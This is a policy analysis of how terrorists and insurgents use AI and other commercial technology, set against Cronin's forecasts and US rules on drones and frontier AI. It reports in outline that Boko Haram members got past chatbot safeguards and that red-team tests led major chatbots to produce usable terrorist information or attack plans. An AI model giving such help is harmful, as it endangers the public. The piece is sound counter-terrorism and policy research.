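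This is strong evidence that an active insurgency used AI for fighting as well as for publicity, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. Former fighters can say what they asked a chatbot and whether they found the answer useful, but they can't easily know what they would have managed without it. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) raises the possibility that the benefit is so far confined to planning and troubleshooting. People who left in 2024 were also describing chatbots from 2024 or earlier, and both the models and their safeguards have changed since.

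Boko Haram also has commanders, specialists and time to train people. The best collection of cases involving individuals and small cells is *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova excluded propaganda and looked for plots in Europe and North America in which generative AI helped with preparation. They identified at least eleven since the start of 2025 and analysed twelve in all. In one recent case, Montreal police arrested a teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack and alleged that he had used AI in the potential planning.

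Eleven is a minimum, because a case is counted only if investigators find the chatbot records and publicly say so. But the number would rise even if AI made no difference to any attack, because plotters, like everyone else, now take their questions to chatbots. A case reported by CSIS shows how hard it is to isolate AI's effect. Indian investigators allege that a man accused over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 learned about explosive devices from both YouTube and ChatGPT. The allegation does not establish whether he needed both sources, only one, or neither.

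Researchers have also tested chatbots directly. Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases, and DW reports that 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. ICCT gives the result as a third of the models, not of the requests. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

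These tests support what Juelich's interviewees said about the safeguards. They do not measure how much a chatbot adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, and a plan that an investigator judges viable on paper still needs someone able to carry it out.

### Lethality

There is little evidence on whether AI has made attacks deadlier. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a study of how wars outside the great-power rivalry could affect catastrophic terrorism, divides the expected harm into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the successful attacks are. The study concludes that more wars of this kind would probably increase the harm, partly because AI would make planning easier. It expresses more confidence about a higher success rate than about more attempts or greater severity.

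The Nigerian interviews and the Western plots mostly concern preparation, which is relevant to the success rate. Neither source compares deaths before and after a group adopted AI, or compares groups that use AI with similar groups that do not. Until someone makes such comparisons, claims that AI has made terrorism more lethal go beyond the data.

CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with a modest gain in competence among less capable attackers. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist organisations are conservative because failure can destroy them. Attacks often fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and a chatbot cannot provide trust, money or practice.

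The brief and Juelich's study both came out on 10 July 2026, and they conflict less than their tone suggests. Byman and Subrahmanian accept that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, and Boko Haram fits that description. In December Byman introduced Juelich's article by writing that the group had used AI to "make itself more deadly". Interviews alone cannot establish that claim, though it may well be true.

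A small gain in capability could do the most harm with biological weapons. According to CSIS, advanced models increasingly outperform trained experts at narrow scientific tasks such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Most terrorist groups also have supporters they do not want to kill, but this does not restrain apocalyptic cults or individuals who want society to collapse. Some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although HSToday notes that the group's use of AI has remained conventional.

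A September 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense criticizes AI companies for concentrating on weapons of mass destruction and doing much less about ordinary attacks. Terrorist bombings have often killed more people than the deadliest chemical terrorist attack, and there has been no nuclear or radiological terrorist attack. Cronin's examples of dynamite and the Kalashnikov also support the article's concern about ordinary attacks. But past deaths are a poor guide to the danger of a pathogen that spreads by itself, so the record is not enough to conclude that the companies' priorities are wrong.

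In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and several colleagues published the Belfer Center paper *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*. In a pre-mortem, analysts assume that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. The paper covers how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports the paper's warning that companies must act now.

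Predictions that could turn out false are an improvement on most writing about terrorism and technology, including Cronin's list. But forecasts of how an attack would happen can be tested only if one happens, so ten years without an attack would not refute them. Governments also cannot use them to judge how likely an attack is.

### Closed and open models

Cronin drew her distinction between closed and open innovation before ChatGPT existed, so applying it to today's models is an inference from her work. By her criteria, the development of frontier models, the most capable of their time, is closed because only a handful of companies can build them. But their use is almost completely open, since anyone with a phone can ask them questions.

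The consumer drone is a closer precedent for this combination than dynamite or the Kalashnikov. Spindel cites an example from Cronin's book, the Chinese manufacturer DJI, whose drones sent their location to the company at every launch. An AI company can likewise record requests, refuse them and close accounts. Boko Haram's trained users got past some of these controls, but a lone plotter who uses a commercial chatbot may leave evidence for the police.

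Open-weight models lack that supervision, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them privately. In this respect they resemble dynamite. By CSIS's count, the model-sharing site Hugging Face offered 368,944 text-generation models on 26 May 2026. Many such models come from independent developers who have little incentive to add safeguards. A March 2026 essay in War on the Rocks argues that violent groups will find these models attractive because they are free and can run on fairly simple devices. Its author discloses that he co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers.

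The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

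By comparison, eight years passed between the Soviet army adopting the Kalashnikov in 1948 and the photograph from Hungary. Insurgents have never obtained nuclear weapons. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, governments may have only months before people can download a model with a similar ability.

That inference is uncertain because Raschka's figure comes from general benchmark scores, which do not measure usefulness for violence. The strongest open-weight models generally need much more computing power than a laptop has, so someone working alone at home without rented computers will be more than three months behind. The attackers in the best-documented cases mostly used well-known commercial chatbots, so convenience seems to have mattered more to them than privacy so far. Better safeguards on commercial products could change that.

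### Cronin's forecasts six years on

Cronin was right that violent groups would widen their range of tools, including small drones, while still relying mainly on guns and bombs. Her forecast about semi-autonomous systems is harder to judge. A quadcopter that steadies itself is semi-autonomous in a weak sense, but the attacks described here do not show that small groups routinely use weapons that find their own targets. CSIS says terrorists can use software that could help a drone find its own targets, but does not describe this as an established practice.

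Cronin's claim about second and third waves only partly fits generative AI. Boko Haram's members were followers, as she expected, because terrorists did not invent the technology and the group took it up as a commercial product, alongside millions of other customers. But her waves also implied a delay while a technology matures, becomes cheaper and goes on sale. Chatbots remove much of that delay, because an insurgent can start using the newest model on the same day as everyone else. One of the traits on her list, being "no longer at the cutting edge", has therefore stopped being a useful guide to which AI systems small groups will adopt.

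Spindel's phrase "full artificial intelligence" is also ambiguous. If she meant a machine with general human abilities, her forecast was not very informative, since nobody had one in 2021. If she meant the most capable systems of the day, Juelich's interviews are evidence against it. Non-state groups cannot build such systems, but they did not need to build them to use them.

Cronin's estimate that artificial general intelligence was "many decades" away has held up worst. There is no agreed test for it, so nobody can date its arrival exactly. But models now beat specialists at parts of their own work, which makes her estimate a poor basis for planning. Her advice to start work on the rules early did not depend on that estimate, and a shorter timescale makes it more urgent.

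## What Cronin would have governments do

Most of the recommendations Cronin makes in a book, several articles and interviews concern ordinary civilian regulation. In her 2020 article on strategic surprise, she calls such regulation "as much a national security imperative as a law enforcement challenge".

### Products

Cronin wants stronger security standards for internet-connected devices, better privacy standards, legal rights over personal data, and protection against the wholesale hacking of databases. Secure devices matter because someone who takes over a car's software remotely can use the car as a weapon. *The Age of Open Assassination* (Cronin, 2020) connects data rights to security as well. Large breaches have exposed personal information about senior American military and civilian experts, while cheap facial recognition has made individuals easier to find. Attackers can use a stolen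 database for some of the reconnaissance that once required an intelligence service.

For drones she suggests geofencing, software that stops an aircraft from entering a mapped area. In the podcast interview that Georgetown Security Studies Review published, she imagined someone replacing a quadcopter's camera with an explosive and flying it over a neighbour's fence. She said this was "something that we should make impossible", perhaps by letting people geofence their own houses. Geofencing wouldn't make such attacks impossible, because it works only if the manufacturer installs it and the owner doesn't disable it. A group that can rig a drone to drop grenades can probably also replace its software. Geofencing would do more to stop careless or impulsive people.

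She also wants more consistent international rules on which 3D-printing files people may download. National rules differ, so a file that one country bans can stay online in another. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, so they might strike down a ban on publishing such files. Printed guns have improved since the Halle attack of 2019. After the killing of the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York in December 2024, police said the pistol they found on the suspect appeared to have printed parts.

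Rules on drones and files are meant to keep tools from attackers, who may get around the rules. Security standards for devices protect the target even when the attacker ignores the law.

### Staff, officers and inventors

Governments need people who understand the technology to write good rules. Cronin told the podcast that members of Congress have no time to become experts and rely on their staff, too few of whom understand the problems. Congress had its own technology advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995.

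Cronin finds a similar gap in the armed forces. In the 2020 article, she calls the officer's career path "anachronistic" and wants people with unusual talents to be able to leave the services and return without penalty. Otherwise, Army Futures Command, which the Army created to modernise its equipment and methods, would consist of officers and officials who had never worked at a start-up or seen one fail. They would struggle to recognise a promising commercial product.

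The Army tried something similar in June 2025, when it commissioned four senior technology figures, including executives from Meta, Palantir and OpenAI, as part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve. This brings in expertise quickly, but it also puts people with a financial interest in military contracts inside the institution that awards them. It leaves out the other half of Cronin's proposal, which would send serving officers into industry.

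Cronin thinks it is too late for the government to recapture digital research on any large scale. She also thinks it would be both impossible and undesirable to coerce companies into serving military aims, as she says Russia and China do. She would instead try to attract inventors. Physicists such as Enrico Fermi joined the Manhattan Project partly because the most advanced research was there, whereas the Wright brothers and Marconi wanted to work for themselves. Today's engineers are more like the Wright brothers and Marconi, so she would appeal to their ideals and have the government bear some of their financial risk.

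Cronin believes bureaucracy deters technologists from working with the military more than politics does. Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, but she cites a survey from that year in which 53 percent of Americans under 29 had great confidence in the military. Such confidence is a poor measure of an engineer's willingness to build software for the military. Her stronger argument is that most start-ups cannot survive the process of winning a defence contract.

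These reforms would mainly help the United States compete with other states. An army that buys commercial technology faster may also defend itself better against small groups, but this does little to protect a school or a shopping centre.

### The middle way

In her 2021 reply in Law and colleagues, Cronin calls her general position "a middle way". She rejects both the repressive power of authoritarian states and what she calls the American laissez-faire approach, which leaves people unprotected from dangerous individuals and small groups. She presents the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as one consequence of that approach. The example is awkward because a sitting president had called his supporters to Washington, and none of her proposals for devices, drones or printed guns would have kept them away.

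Almost anyone could accept the middle way when it is described so generally. Her specific proposals define it more clearly. Most of them place duties on manufacturers and on organisations that hold data, and few give the police new powers over suspects. She also told the podcast that facial recognition raises the questions of whether everyone should be able to use it and how to protect citizens when the police do. She did not answer either. She said that balancing privacy and safety was a question for the next generation, but that legislators had to start on the legal framework now.

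### Why this is not another war on terror

Cronin warns that terrorists are gaining new weapons, but she has argued for less military action abroad. Thirteen years after the attacks of September 2001, she argued in *Is this How to Win the “War on Terrorism”?* that the United States did not know what the end of that war would look like.

She returned to the subject in an article for the journal *Survival* in 2021, as American troops left Afghanistan. IISS's *Survival October-November 2021* (2021) summarises her argument that fighting terrorists far from the American homeland no longer makes sense when resources are limited and domestic terrorism is rising. In the title, she calls for a move from "global counter-insurgency" to "strongpoint defence". The historian John Lewis Gaddis had used the second term for the diplomat George Kennan's early Cold War strategy of defending a few vital industrial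 regions rather than the whole border of the communist world. Applied to terrorism, the strategy implies protecting what matters most and accepting that some distant groups will survive.

*What lies over the horizon?* (Archambault, 2025) reports that Cronin saw Joe Biden's "over-the-horizon" counterterrorism as an overdue return to something like his earlier plan for Afghanistan. This approach uses strikes by drones, aircraft and special forces, with few or no troops based in the country. As vice-president, Biden had favoured a small force of this kind over a larger war. Archambault doubts that the United States could go back to that plan, because it lost its local partners and much of its intelligence when it left Afghanistan. One such drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, and another killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, a year later.

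This strategy is easier to reconcile with great-power competition than Cronin's criticism of state-centred planning suggests, because fighting fewer distant campaigns would free money and troops for deterring China.

She also opposes some uses of force because others learn from them. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the general who commanded Iran's Quds Force, which conducts military operations abroad. Cronin called him a "heinous enemy" and agreed that the United States was better off without him in the short term. But the strike killed a senior official of a state with which the United States was not at war, and the US government boasted about it.

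Cronin begins with the history of assassination, which weak states long favoured as a tactic against strong ones. From the eighteenth century most states moved to ban it, partly, she thinks, out of self-interest, because the ban protected the leaders of powerful countries. Governments still killed people secretly, but their denials reinforced the rule. Killing openly weakens the rule at a time when drones and commercial technology are helping minor powers and non-state actors to reach individuals.

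She therefore asked the president to stop describing the killing as a personal matter and called for officials from several agencies to assess the strategic effects of such strikes in advance. She also urged American leaders to accept that they had lost their monopoly on precise targeting and to resist the temptation to kill senior officials of other governments.

Her reasoning about who benefits from the rule is persuasive, but the effect of one strike on it is hard to measure. Her own examples include Russian poisonings in Britain in 2006 and 2018 and North Korea's use of a nerve agent at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, so the rule was already weak. Her warning about retaliation has more direct support. In 2022 American prosecutors charged a member of Iran's Revolutionary Guards with trying to hire someone to murder John Bolton, a former national security adviser, probably in revenge for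 Soleimani's killing. But the alleged plot relied on a hired killer and needed no new technology.

### Avant's objections

In Law and colleagues, Avant complains that Cronin overlooks harm by governments. The complaint also applies to Cronin's policies, which rely on states to regulate technology. In reply, Cronin lists cases from her book, including the Pennsylvania National Guard's use of a Gatling gun against strikers in 1892 and the American government's repression of immigrants in the Palmer Raids of 1919. She also denies presenting states as the only bodies that can govern technology. The cases show that she doesn't ignore state violence, and her essay on Soleimani is better evidence because it criticises a recent American decision. But Avant was also asking what would stop a government from misusing the authority it gains over technology, and Cronin's historical examples make that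 question more pressing.

Avant also complained that Cronin passes over governance by companies and civil society. She cited the Global Network Initiative, in which companies, campaigners and academics work to limit repression and violence on the internet, and Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that exposes the use of technology against people's rights. She argued that states can fall under the influence of narrow interests and tend to regulate better when businesses and civil society also commit to public goals.

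Cronin replied that internet governance would be "a different book", and that some of the devices she studies use radio or satellite links. She then listed several bodies that work on robotics and AI, including the United Nations and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Her reply is a reasonable defence of the book's scope but an inadequate one of its policy advice, because manufacturers decide which uses a drone or a chatbot will block, whether or not the internet is involved. She had given a better answer a year earlier, when she told the podcast that cooperation among companies and work at the UN were both "crucial".

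Avant's hardest question was how to regulate. Cronin writes in her book that regulation is not strangulation. Avant agreed, but replied that regulating is "not straightforward", especially when policymakers lack technical skill, as Cronin admits. Bad rules can impede beneficial uses and drive otherwise law-abiding people to break the law. Avant's example was Edward Snowden, who leaked secret documents about American surveillance. Cronin does not answer this objection in her reply. Better-informed staff would help legislators write good rules, but she gives them no test for deciding when a restriction does more harm than it prevents.

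### American rules in 2025 and 2026

Some recent American policy resembles Cronin's proposals, though that is not evidence that she influenced it. Practice on geofencing has moved away from what she proposes. In January 2025 DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, stopped automatically blocking flights into most restricted areas of the United States and began showing warnings that pilots can dismiss. Federal law had never required the blocks.

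The government has done more to stop drones in flight. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to propose limits on flights over critical sites such as power stations. In December Congress gave trained state and local police the power to jam or seize dangerous drones. Until then, only a few federal departments could do this. The change could help at a stadium, where local officers are likely to arrive first. But it also gives many more agencies a power that can disrupt lawful flights, so Avant's question about misuse applies too.

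Other measures reflect great-power competition. A second order of June 2025 promoted American drone manufacturing and routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. That December, the Federal Communications Commission cited national security and stopped approving most new foreign-made models for sale, but left earlier models on the market. These rules may reduce Chinese access to American data and supply chains. They do little about small groups, which can also use American drones to carry grenades.

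State laws on AI come closer to the middle way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). For a company at the revenue threshold, the maximum fine for a first violation is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Congress had passed no comparable law by 4 December 2026 (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

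These laws offer part of the answer Avant wanted. The state requires disclosure, the company writes its own safety plan, and outside researchers can compare the plan with what the company does. Companies don't need a licence from either state to build a model. But a published plan can be weak, and disclosure alone does not prevent harm.

The Californian law also focuses on catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The dangers it lists include expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. A chatbot that helps an insurgent repair a roadside bomb would generally fall outside that definition, even though most evidence of misuse so far concerns conventional attacks.

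These laws become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. They can still penalise the company for breaking its safety plan, but no regulator can recall the copies. The developer can't see how people use the model privately, so it has few incidents to report. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and someone who does this at home falls below the laws' $500 million revenue threshold. American regulators may be unable to enforce a fine against a foreign developer with no office or assets in the United States.

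Governments therefore have the most influence before a model's release, when they can require tests or delay publication. Afterwards they have to restrict what an attacker still needs, such as explosives or laboratory supplies, and protect the targets. Cronin's standards for connected devices would still help, because a well-secured water pump is harder to hack whichever model wrote the attack code.
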